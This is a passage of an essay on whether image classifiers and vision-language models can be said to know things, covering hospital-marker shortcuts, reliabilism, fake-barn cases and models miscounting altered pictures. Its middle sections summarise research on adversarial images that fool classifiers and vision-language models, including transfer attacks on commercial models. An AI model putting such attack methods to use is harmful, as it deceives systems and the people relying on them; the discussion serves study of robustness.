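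Showing that a model contains information about the hospital is easier than showing that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this point and describes an attempt to remove the information from a model that reads tissue slides. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of what identified the hospital was evidently not needed for the diagnosis. But removing such information can also discard something useful, according to the review, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tries to find the parts of a network that read a hospital code in the corner of the film, using methods developed for language models.

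Better data can remove some shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect one kind of shortcut at a time in collections of Covid chest X-rays. In a collection assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which X-rays were positive. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences, though they could contain other shortcuts that nobody looked for.

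### The Blue Bus

A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still be highly accurate wherever hospitals use it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that its users would have justified beliefs but no knowledge. A doctor who trusts the classifier, in his sense, treats its output as enough for belief. If the classifier is right more than 90% of the time, the doctor's beliefs will mostly be true, and a reliabilist will count them as justified. But such a belief can still be true only by luck, like a correct belief about the time formed by looking at a stopped clock.

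Vandenburgh thinks luck enters the two cases differently. Reading clocks is a good way to tell the time, and the bad luck is only that this clock is broken, whereas luck is part of the method when a classifier uses a shortcut. He therefore prefers to compare shortcuts to a well-known puzzle about evidence in court. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Someone who blames the company has an 80% chance of being right. Yet most people think that a court should not hold the company liable on this evidence alone, and that nobody could know from it that the company was responsible.

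He says the comparison suits some classifiers for two reasons. First, a classifier that hardly ever reports a rare disease will nearly always be right, whatever features it relies on, just as the always-"occupied" box was. Second, training usually rewards accuracy regardless of how the classifier achieves it. He adds that knowledge matters in practice because, according to many philosophers, one should stop investigating a question and act on the answer only when one knows it. On this view, a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has a disease should order another test.

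One objection to the Blue Bus comparison is that a classifier inspects the individual patient's film, while the bus company's market share would have been the same whichever bus had crashed. The pneumonia study contains both kinds of evidence. Ranking films by hospital alone is much like blaming the Blue Bus company, because it relies only on how common pneumonia is at each hospital. But the network also separated sick from healthy patients within each hospital, with AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733. The hospital's overall pneumonia rate can't explain that, though differences between wards may explain some of it.

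Looking at the individual case is not enough, though. A witness might see the bus but notice only that it was on the High Street, where 80% of buses belong to Blue Bus. Her evidence is about this bus, but she would have had the same evidence if a rival's bus had been there. A witness who noticed the colour of the paint has better evidence, even if the rival has a few blue buses too, because the paint depends on who owns the bus. The classifier that uses only the marker is like the first witness. One that responds to white patches in the lungs is like the second, because pneumonia causes the patches, even though they are not a perfect sign of it.

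Most real classifiers are somewhere in between. Suppose a network combines the two kinds of evidence in the way probability theory recommends:

odds of pneumonia given the film = odds of pneumonia at this hospital × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely the lungs' appearance is if the patient has pneumonia than if not. If *L* is 3, the probability of pneumonia is 61% at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of films show pneumonia, and 3.5% at the NIH, where 1.2% do. With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier would label identical lungs "pneumonia" at Mount Sinai and "no pneumonia" at the NIH. Using the hospital's rate is not a mistake, since a sensible doctor also considers how common a disease is among her patients. But the more that rate contributes to a diagnosis, the more the diagnosis resembles a verdict against the Blue Bus company.

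Vandenburgh explains what is missing in terms of safety. If a marker can trigger the output "Covid" when the lungs are healthy, and such a film could easily have come up, a user who believes the output has an unsafe belief even when the belief is true. The same reasoning applies to the classifier's own belief, because a user who trusts the classifier forms her belief in the same situations in which it gives that output. His point about when to stop investigating applies only to users, since it concerns what a doctor should do with an output, not what the classifier knows.

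A classifier that relies on features of the lungs can also lose safety when a different hospital uses it. Vandenburgh imagines one that distinguishes Covid from healthy lungs but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but none are safe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because even when it is right, it could easily have been given a SARS patient's X-ray instead and diagnosed Covid.

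### An irrelevant variable that never changes the answer

It would be too strict to deny knowledge whenever an irrelevant feature enters the calculation. Vandenburgh shows this with a small program that has to determine whether *x* is 0 or 1. It receives *x* and an irrelevant variable *y*, which is also 0 or 1, and calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

It outputs *x* = 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5, and *x* = 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs:

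| *x* | *y* | *z* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *x* = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *x* = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *x* = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | *x* = 1 |

When both variables are 1, *y* raises *z* from 1 to 1.3, so a method like a saliency map would reasonably highlight *y*. The output is still right in every row. It is also sensitive and adherent, because it changes whenever *x* changes and never changes with *y* alone. If *x* stands for disease in the lungs and *y* for a hospital marker, the program uses the marker in its calculation, but the marker never affects the answer.

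A slightly different formula would make *y* a harmful shortcut. With *z* = *x* + 0.6*y*, an input of *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives 0.6, and the program wrongly outputs *x* = 1. A saliency map could highlight *y* in both programs, so telling them apart requires testing the case where the marker is present without the disease.

The edited Covid films can be read in the same way. Giving the positive film the other marker lowered its log odds by more than five, but the detector still put the probability of Covid at 98.8%, so the marker affected the calculation without deciding the answer. The negative film with a positive marker is closer to the case that matters, healthy lungs with a misleading marker, and the detector could no longer determine whether it showed Covid. The first result therefore doesn't show that the detector's true belief about the infected patient was sensitive. Showing that would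 require a film of the same patient with the same marker and clear lungs.

### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers think justified belief requires none of this inspection. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed "computational reliabilism" in 2018, originally for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it, whether or not the person knows how. Such a system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, and its makers must have designed, coded and maintained it in line with "reliability indicators". These indicators cover the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and the social processes by which a research community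 comes to regard it as reliable.

High test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is reliable. Durán discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features and scored about 95%. Its makers checked for several technical faults and found none that explained the score. Durán still calls it unreliable, noting that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well while misdescribing how the planets move. The Covid detectors would fail by his standard too, because they did badly at other hospitals and relied on the corners of the film, which radiologists don't use to diagnose Covid.

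Shortcuts that work everywhere are a problem for the theory. Suppose a detector relies on the patient's age and sex and is right most of the time at every hospital that uses it. If the indicators matter only as evidence that outputs are usually true, they should count in the detector's favour, and it doesn't matter that it ignores the lungs. If they can count against it even though its outputs are usually true, the theory depends on something besides reliability. Conee and Feldman required any solution to the generality problem to remain reliabilist in spirit, and it seems fair to require the same of this theory. Vandenburgh would accept the first reading as an account of justification but say that knowledge requires more. The two views may then disagree less about the detector than about whether doctors need knowledge or only justified belief.

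The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a different objection. He argues that reliability can't depend only on how often an algorithm is right, because one error may be too rare to affect the success rate and yet so serious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program with an excellent record that identifies the wrong person as a suspect. He replies to Humphreys that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so we should suspend or revise our assessment in the light of that indicator. This explains how a single error can be informative. If a network misses an obvious collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, the error may be a sign that nobody tested it on such patients. But Durán's reply makes the success rate matter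 less and the indicators more, which adds to the difficulty about shortcuts.

All of this concerns people who believe an algorithm's output. One could try to apply Durán's definition to the network's own belief, since the definition doesn't require the believer to know about the indicators. But then, strangely, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because one team followed good scientific practice and the other found the same weights by accident. The functional accounts of meaning had a similar consequence for the coin-seeking agent. A reliabilist can avoid this difference in justification by treating the indicators as evidence for people about a network's reliability, and letting the network's own justification depend only on how it performs.

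### What a patient can dispute

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) also criticize reliabilism about machine learning, though they accept it as an account of when people are justified in believing an output. An expert birdwatcher can know which bird she sees without being able to explain how she recognized it, and they think a well-trained network can be a source of knowledge in the same way. But they think reliabilism can't morally justify decisions that seriously affect people. Those affected must be able to contest such a decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. A prisoner whose risk score keeps him in jail can't argue with the score or give the algorithm new information. They want institutions that use such algorithms to have human procedures for contesting decisions and holding somebody accountable, and to keep checking whether an algorithm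 still suits the population it serves.

This is an objection to relying on the output, not to the claim that it can be known. A classifier's diagnosis that is sensitive, safe and true remains so even if the patient has no way to appeal. But one of their arguments does bear on knowledge. They write that a risk score may show how many of 10,000 similar prisoners will probably be arrested again, but can't explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be. This resembles the complaint about the Blue Bus company. If the argument is sound, a reliable score based only on group statistics would fall short of knowledge as well as moral justification, and Smart and colleagues have conceded more to reliabilism than they needed to.

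The argument is weaker against a good X-ray classifier than against a risk score. A risk score predicts what someone will do from facts about people like him, whereas the classifier uses a film that can be affected by disease already in the patient's chest. A radiologist can check the diagnosis by looking at the lungs, and the patient can have a laboratory test. Neither check shows whether the classifier used the lungs, because a diagnosis based on the marker may also be correct.

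## Images altered to fool a classifier, and which possible errors matter

Classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see, as well as to visible ones like the marker in the corner of an X-ray. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives a different output. In the most famous case, from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified a photo of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% probability, after a change that left the photo looking the same. A network's score adds up small contributions from many pixels, so changes too small to notice can move the score a long way if they all push it in the same direction.

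Such images cast doubt on whether a classifier knows what is in front of it even when it is right. If it would have misclassified an almost identical picture, it seemingly could easily have been wrong about the one it got right. Whether that follows depends on what the invisible patterns in the altered images are and on which possible errors count as close.

### Patterns that only networks detect

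Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as flukes of the training data or of the mathematics. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit patterns that really do help to classify pictures. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture *x*, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Let *y* be +1 if the picture shows a dog and −1 if it shows a cat, and let E stand for the average over all pictures, with *f* scaled so that its own average is zero. Then:

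useful: E[*y*·*f*(*x*)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of *y*·*f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Here δ is any change to the picture within a fixed limit. A feature is useful if its value tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is also robust if this remains true after the most damaging change within that limit.

A feature can be extremely useful without being robust. Suppose a visible measurement *v* averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, while a hidden measurement *h* averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On its own, *v* gives the right answer for 84% of animals and *h* for practically all of them. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average for dogs divided by its variance:

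score = *v* + 500*h*

A positive score means "dog". A typical dog scores 1 + 25 = 26. If someone lowers both measurements by 0.1, the score becomes 0.9 − 25 = −24.1, and the classifier outputs "cat". A person who can perceive only *v* will see no difference and think the mistake absurd. But a classifier that ignored *h* would make far more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave training pictures new labels and altered each picture just enough for an already trained network to output its new label. To a person, the result was a collection of ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal pictures with the right labels:

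| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would get about 10% right. The last row is the most striking because every dog there might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would have labelled normal dogs as cats and got almost everything wrong. The new network can only have learned from the invisible patterns, so these must carry information about what normal pictures show. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same patterns.

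Eric Wallace objected that the original network had learned from correct labels, and that its knowledge leaked into the new one through the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues agree but reply that only the invisible patterns could have carried that knowledge. They also concede that some adversarial examples may have other causes, because Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some from which a new network can't learn anything useful.

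A later experiment makes the invisible patterns look less like real features of dogs and cats. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the patterns under other kinds of training, in which a network learns from unlabeled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts. The patterns were of little use there, while robust features remained useful. They conclude that the patterns are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training.

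### Signal, noise or artefact

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks some of the patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts are regular effects that arise when an instrument processes a signal from the world. Examples are lens flare and the change in pitch of a passing train's horn. Someone who doesn't understand the change in pitch may conclude that the horn itself is changing its note, but weather forecasters who understand the effect use it with radar to measure speed. An artefact can therefore be a good basis for some conclusions and a bad one for others, so scientists need to know where it comes from before they rely on it.

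Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't perceive it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and a bird's plumage can have real markings that people can't see. He proposes that researchers classify the features networks use, find out which designs and training methods produce them, and look for the same feature with many different methods. A feature that many methods find is less likely to be an artefact. The evidence on this is mixed so far, since the patterns transfer between networks of different designs but transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways.

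His question is about what scientists may conclude from a network's output. In judging the network's own belief, a reliabilist would care only whether the pattern accompanies dogs wherever people use the network. An artefact of one type of camera would be as bad a basis as a hospital marker, because the connection would disappear with a new camera. But an artefact that arises whenever a network of this design processes a picture of a dog would be no worse a basis than fur.

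### How easily current systems are fooled

Developers can make networks harder to fool by training them on altered images, though this has drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public ranking of networks tested with the same four attacks, which includes 30 networks for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for a selection of these 30 when an attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. They classified about 70% to 79% of normal photographs correctly, and 39% to 54% under attack. As the paper's title indicates, a network can resist such attacks without sorting things into categories as people do.

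Vision-language models have the same weakness, though some are much more vulnerable than others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers could completely control a model's caption by changing pixel values by a single step in 255, and that neither sharper images nor a larger language model helped. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an invisible change to an image turned a model's answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance". The attack could produce a particular wrong answer more than 45% of the time on one small open model, given a large enough change, but only about 2% of the time on another.

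Attackers don't always need access to the model they target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports attacks that used a different model to work out changes to both a picture and its caption. The target model was then asked whether the two matched. One such attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small versions of GPT-4.1, and 33% and 47% on two small versions of GPT-5. This suggests that robustness can improve from one generation to the next, though the attack still worked some of the time on all four models. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

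### Henry and the fake barns

Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled an unaltered photograph of a panda. If someone had altered that photograph, the classifier might have output "gibbon". This would be a failure of adherence, because the animal would still be a panda but the classifier would no longer believe it. If someone had instead altered a photograph of a gibbon, the classifier might have output "panda", and its belief that the animal is a panda would have been false. This second error is the one that threatens safety in Sosa's original sense. Sensitivity is less of a problem, since the obvious way for the belief to be false is that the camera was pointing at some other animal and nobody altered the photograph. Either error counts against the classifier only if it is a close possibility.

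The best-known case about possibilities of this kind comes from Goldman, who admits that his own earlier theory, on which a fact must cause the belief in it, can't handle it. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they pass, including a barn. He has excellent eyesight, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look at it carefully. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that have no back walls or interiors but look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has only just arrived and hasn't passed any of them. He is looking at a real barn, and it causes his belief in the normal way, but he would have believed the same thing if a façade had been standing there. Most readers who are told this want to take back the claim that he knows.

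Henry's evidence is the same in both versions, so the difference must lie in his surroundings. He can't tell a real barn from a façade, just as Sam may be unable to tell Judy from Trudy. Henry could have been looking at a façade in either version, but on Goldman's explanation the façades in the district make that possibility relevant. Goldman then asks what we should say if the only façades are in Sweden, or if there was once a single one in Sweden and it no longer exists. He doesn't decide, though he notes that people take an alternative more seriously when it is likely, when it resembles the actual situation, or when someone has just mentioned it. If mentioning an alternative can make it relevant, an audience at a security conference might deny that a classifier knows anything while the owner of the same classifier says that it does.

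Vandenburgh applies the case to adversarial examples and concludes that their mere possibility doesn't prevent knowledge. We learn things from what people tell us even though we can't always detect a convincing lie, and from looking at zebras even though somebody could disguise a mule as one. Such deceptions matter only where they are likely. Similarly, he argues, a classifier can support knowledge if it is used where attacks are unlikely, even if any competent attacker could fool it. Its owners can make attacks unlikely by controlling who can submit images. They can't do this on social media, where people who want to avoid face recognition have a reason to alter their photographs, so a classifier used there may need to withstand attacks.

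He is writing about users' beliefs, but his argument also applies to the classifier's beliefs, which depend on the same images. The user's belief can differ from the classifier's when she sees the picture herself. If she is shown an altered panda labeled "gibbon", she will reject the label, but with an altered X-ray she may be unable to tell that the label is wrong.

### Why a nearby image is not a nearby possibility

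Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to define the distance between two situations as the distance between the images they produce, for example the average difference between corresponding pixels. That definition would make an adversarial example one of the closest possibilities, because the altered image differs so little from the original.

His first case is a patient who stands a few centimetres to one side during a chest X-ray. Hardly anything in the world has changed, but pixels that showed rib now show lung, so the distance between the images can be large. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the values along it by the full 255 steps, while the attacks on ImageNet networks allowed changes of at most 4. His second case is a hacker who alters a hospital's records so that a healthy patient's X-ray is identical to the film of someone with Covid. The distance between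 those images is zero, but a great deal would have had to happen for the healthy patient's record to contain that image.

Altered photographs are like the hacked record in that somebody has to want the error, work out the change and get the image to the classifier. The altered pixel values are close to the originals, but chance seldom produces such a change. In an experiment with German traffic signs, discussed again below, a network was right about 97% of normal images, 95% of images with one kind of random noise and only 8% of adversarial ones. The noise and the attack may not have been equally strong, but the gap is very wide.

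Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold. If a wildlife website receives 10,000 photographs of pandas a month and labels them all correctly, but also labels ten altered photographs of other animals "panda", about one "panda" output in 1,000 is false. If it receives only 90 photographs of real pandas, the same ten altered photographs make one output in ten false. The same number of attacks can therefore leave a common label safe but make a rare one unsafe. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, which brings back the problem about lotteries and rubbish chutes.

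Baumann (2008) argues in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that defenders of safety have no definition of closeness that is neither trivial nor open to counterexamples. He imagines two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, who disguise themselves as each other with perfect masks. Frank sees Gottit running from a bank at the one moment when his Nogood mask slips. Frank surely knows that the robber is Gottit, yet he could easily have seen Nogood in a Gottit mask and falsely believed that the robber was Gottit. If we call that possibility remote because the robber would not have been Gottit, we exclude it just because the belief would have been false, and that rule would make every true belief safe.

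A defender of safety can reply that Frank's basis includes seeing the mask slip, which he would not have seen if he had merely seen Nogood in disguise. Baumann doubts that this difference is enough, because the view of Gottit's face would be just as convincing either way. His warning about triviality also applies to classifiers, so we can't call adversarial images remote just because classifiers get them wrong. Vandenburgh's measure avoids this mistake because it relies on how often people submit altered images, which we can estimate without looking at the classifier's outputs.

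Goldman adds a condition that might protect a classifier's knowledge even where attackers are active. For him, a possible error counts against knowledge only if it would arise from an appearance that is the same in every respect that helps to cause the belief. Suppose Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves visit the field, and he would mistake one for a dog, but this hardly shows that he doesn't know the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look different to him in ways that matter to his belief. Façades meet Goldman's condition. An altered image of a gibbon may not, because a real panda has black and white fur as well as the invisible patterns that go with pandas. If the fur contributes to the classifier's usual output of "panda", the error about the gibbon doesn't count against its knowledge. But this depends on which layer of the network we treat as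 the appearance, since images that differ greatly in an early layer can be almost the same in the last one.

### Strange errors

In a paper criticizing the ideal of "trustworthy AI", Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that the kind of error matters as well as its probability. They call an error strange if it results from a change that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. In an example they take from Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes from photographs of other things. He is nearly always right, but occasionally says that a cube is a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks this would destroy our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified, however good his record.

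Rathkopf and Heinrichs use the example to argue that users need more than an error rate to decide how far to trust an output. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and an AI system gets 990 right, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. We know roughly what the doctor's mistakes are like, because we make similar ones, but we can't anticipate the system's. A simple reliabilist view leaves out this difference and counts the system's answer as better justified. They also point out that strange errors can occur without an attacker. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers chose because networks get them badly wrong.

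That last point weakens Vandenburgh's case more than the example of Roger does. If ordinary photographs can produce the same kind of error, keeping attackers out is not enough, just as it would not prevent errors about a bus lying on its side. He replies that strangeness is a matter of perspective. Mistaking papier-mâché for a barn would seem very strange to someone who thought about the world in terms of what things are made of. Knowledge, he argues, depends on how likely the error is. This seems right about safety, which does not depend on how foolish a false belief would be. ImageNet-A does not settle how likely such errors are either, because its photographs were chosen for being hard.

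The strangeness of an error may still be evidence. Roger's calling a cube a hippopotamus suggests that he doesn't recognize cubes in the way we assumed, so we can no longer tell which of his future answers to doubt. This gives users a reason for caution, but it doesn't easily show whether the network's own belief is knowledge, because the definition depends on what strikes people as radical. Oddly, a wilder error counts less against knowledge on Williamson's version of safety, because that version considers false beliefs in similar propositions, and "this is a box" is much more like "this is a cube" than "this is a hippopotamus" is.

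Humphreys proposed that a model should count as reliable only if its answer to every possible input is within an agreed distance of the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that testing cannot show that a model meets this condition for every input, and that insisting on it could mean rejecting an accurate model in favor of one that makes more mistakes, but of a familiar kind.

Human perception is also less secure than the contrast with machines suggests. Elsayed and colleagues made altered images that fool people who see them only briefly. When Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose, the participants guessed correctly much more often than chance. One explanation is that people distinguish between what something resembles and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one, but most classifiers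 have to give a single label and so can't express the difference. A person can also look again or view the object from another side, whereas a network with fixed weights will make the same mistake if it receives the same image again.

### Classifiers that withhold a claim to know

One could instead build a classifier that recognizes when its surroundings, or its images, have become unfamiliar. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, propose "epistemic classifiers", which add a check to a trained network and attach "I know", "I may know" or "I don't know" to each output. They start from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and drop the requirement of truth, because a system in use can't look up the right answer. The network's output counts as its belief, and the check looks for a justification in the training data:

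1. The network processes the new image and produces a label.
2. In each of a few chosen layers, the program compares the network's internal numbers for this image with those for every training image, and picks out the training images within a set distance.
3. It collects the labels of these neighbours from all the chosen layers. If any layer has no neighbours, it discards the whole collection.
4. If the collection contains only the network's own label, the verdict is "I know". If it contains that label and others, the verdict is "I may know". Otherwise it is "I don't know".

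A traffic sign shows why the program should consult more than one layer:

| Neighbours in an early layer | Neighbours in a late layer | Network's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop signs | stop signs | "stop" | "I know" |
| stop signs | give-way signs | "give way" | "I may know" |
| none | stop signs | "stop" | "I don't know" |

The middle row shows the pattern expected of an adversarial example. An altered stop sign still resembles other stop signs in the early layer, but by the late layer it resembles give-way signs. A program that checked only the late layer would not detect the problem.

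The set distance matters a great deal. If it is tiny, no image has neighbours and every verdict is "I don't know". If it is huge, every image has neighbours of all kinds and every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that gave the most verdicts of "I know" on a separate set of images. They compared the method with a common alternative, which accepts an output whenever the network's highest probability is above a threshold:

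| Images and method | Normal images accepted | Of these, correct | Adversarial images accepted | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, threshold | 62.2% | 99.8% | 85.1% | 2.6% |
| Handwritten digits, neighbours | 59.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | none |
| Traffic signs, threshold | 46.6% | 100% | 63.1% | 6.4% |
| Traffic signs, neighbours | 48.8% | 99.9% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The threshold method accepted more adversarial images than normal ones, so a network's confidence doesn't protect against these attacks. Checking neighbours removed all the false claims to know about digits and most of those about signs. The remaining 14% are a worry because nearly all of those outputs were wrong. The check also gave the verdict "I know" for fewer than half of the normal signs, although the underlying network was right about 97.4% of them. Since the attacks targeted only the network, the test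 doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who knew about it.

Despite its name, the check is closer to safety than to justification in the traditional sense. The neighbours stand in for close possibilities, and "I know" requires the network's label to be true of all of them. The check is closer still to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, on which a machine knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its state. The differences are that the program considers similar states as well as identical ones, and that it looks only at situations in the training data.

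The check therefore also has the problem of measuring possibilities by the distance between images. Virani and colleagues say that their most serious difficulty is the gap between mathematical distance and difference in meaning, especially in early layers. The check would give the same verdict for the hacked X-ray as for the real one, because the images are identical. It also doesn't test sensitivity. If nearly all the training films with a certain hospital marker came from sick patients, a new film with the marker could easily have only sick patients' films as neighbours, and the verdict would be "I know" whatever the state of the patient's lungs.

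The check improves on the bare network by Goldman's standard, that a mechanism should produce true beliefs or at least hold back false ones, but only if the verdict controls what the system does next. If a car brakes for every output of "stop", whatever the verdict, the system still acts on its false beliefs, and "I don't know" is only information for whoever reads the log.

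## Vision-language models that miscount altered familiar objects

An adversarial example changes a classifier's output even though people see no difference in the picture. Vision-language models also fail in the opposite way, giving the same answer after a change that people notice at once. Asked how many legs a dog has, a model may answer four when the picture shows five. That answer probably comes from the model's prior, meaning what its training makes likely before it takes the picture into account. On ordinary pictures the prior and the picture agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

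### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first showed the models 66 unaltered pictures of familiar things and asked them to identify each one and, in most cases, to count some part of it. All five models answered every question correctly.

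The team then altered the pictures. An image generator drew 91 common animals from the side and added a leg to each, which gave 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and people kept only pictures in which the number of legs was clear. Other pictures showed an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe, a flag with a star missing, or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Besides accuracy, the team recorded how often a model gave the particular wrong answer that one would expect from someone who had not looked, such as four for the dog:

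| Altered pictures | Right answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces on a board | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The models correctly counted the legs of 2.50% of the five-legged mammals and 1.01% of the three-legged birds. The overall mean slightly overstates their accuracy on altered images because the score for illusions includes the original versions. On altered illusions alone the models scored 23.74%, which lowers the mean to about 13%. Unlike the other categories, the patterned grids are the team's own invention, so no model can have learned what to expect. In each grid, one cell breaks the pattern that all the others follow, and the models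 often gave the number that would have continued it.

The models gave these answers consistently. When the team asked two of them each question five times, they gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and rated their confidence at 91% on average. When asked directly whether a picture showed, for example, an animal with four legs, the five models mostly said yes to altered pictures too. An answer that is this stable, and that fits what the model says when the question changes, could reasonably be called a belief.

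### How newer models do

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a later test, covers newer models and a wider range of subjects. It uses 554 matched pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears in one picture and four in the other. The test covered 16 models, most from families with 2026 releases, with reasoning switched off. On average, they counted correctly in 91.6% of the unaltered pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, while the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 64.6% on altered pictures. People scored 98.9% on unaltered pictures and 97.5% on altered ones.

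Getting half right is much better than getting 17% right, but the pictures were different and the models chose from four options. On the older pictures, progress has been uneven. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 30.72% right overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, reran four of the tasks on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that 11.6% of answers were right and 76.7% were the expected wrong answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the expected wrong answer to 84.5% of counting questions about altered pictures but was right about 85.1% of altered industrial images, so the prior's influence depends heavily on the subject.

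The most recent results cover two pictures from the 2025 set, a rhea (a large flightless bird) with three legs and a wolf with five. *BaseRSI* (2026), published in November, reports 21 answers per picture from several closed models. All 21 answers for the rhea were "two". For the wolf, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly answered "five" in all three of its runs, and the other 18 answers were "four". Two pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failure still occurs.

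### Where the usual number enters

The models' mistakes seem to begin when they recognize the subject. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, or changed them beyond recognition, and accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% while the share of expected wrong answers fell by more than half. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their altered pictures except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. They also replaced words such as "parrot" in the question with "animal", which made almost no difference. So seeing the parrot is apparently enough to make the model answer "two", even when the question doesn't name the bird.

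Presenting the task in an unfamiliar way also helps. Alam turned the pictures upside down and asked the models to count "visible" legs but report them as "ITEMs". Together these changes raised accuracy on altered animals from 3.6% to 22.2%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the unfamiliarity, because the word "visible" also makes the question more explicit.

Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to test whether models miscount because they can't see the extra leg. It has a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers and a language model that produces the answer from them. They trained a simple probe on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95.26% of the time. A similar probe on the last layer of the language model was still right 89.08% of the time. Yet the complete model did no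 better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

The probe may not have been detecting legs, though. An image generator had edited the five-legged pictures, and editing can leave traces that a probe could detect instead. If the probe did detect legs, the model contained information about the fifth leg right up to its last layer without using it, like the sensor data on the hard drive of Flint's go-kart. On the definition used here, a state that distinguishes four legs from five but doesn't guide the model's answers is not a belief, so we shouldn't conclude that the model secretly believes there is a fifth leg.

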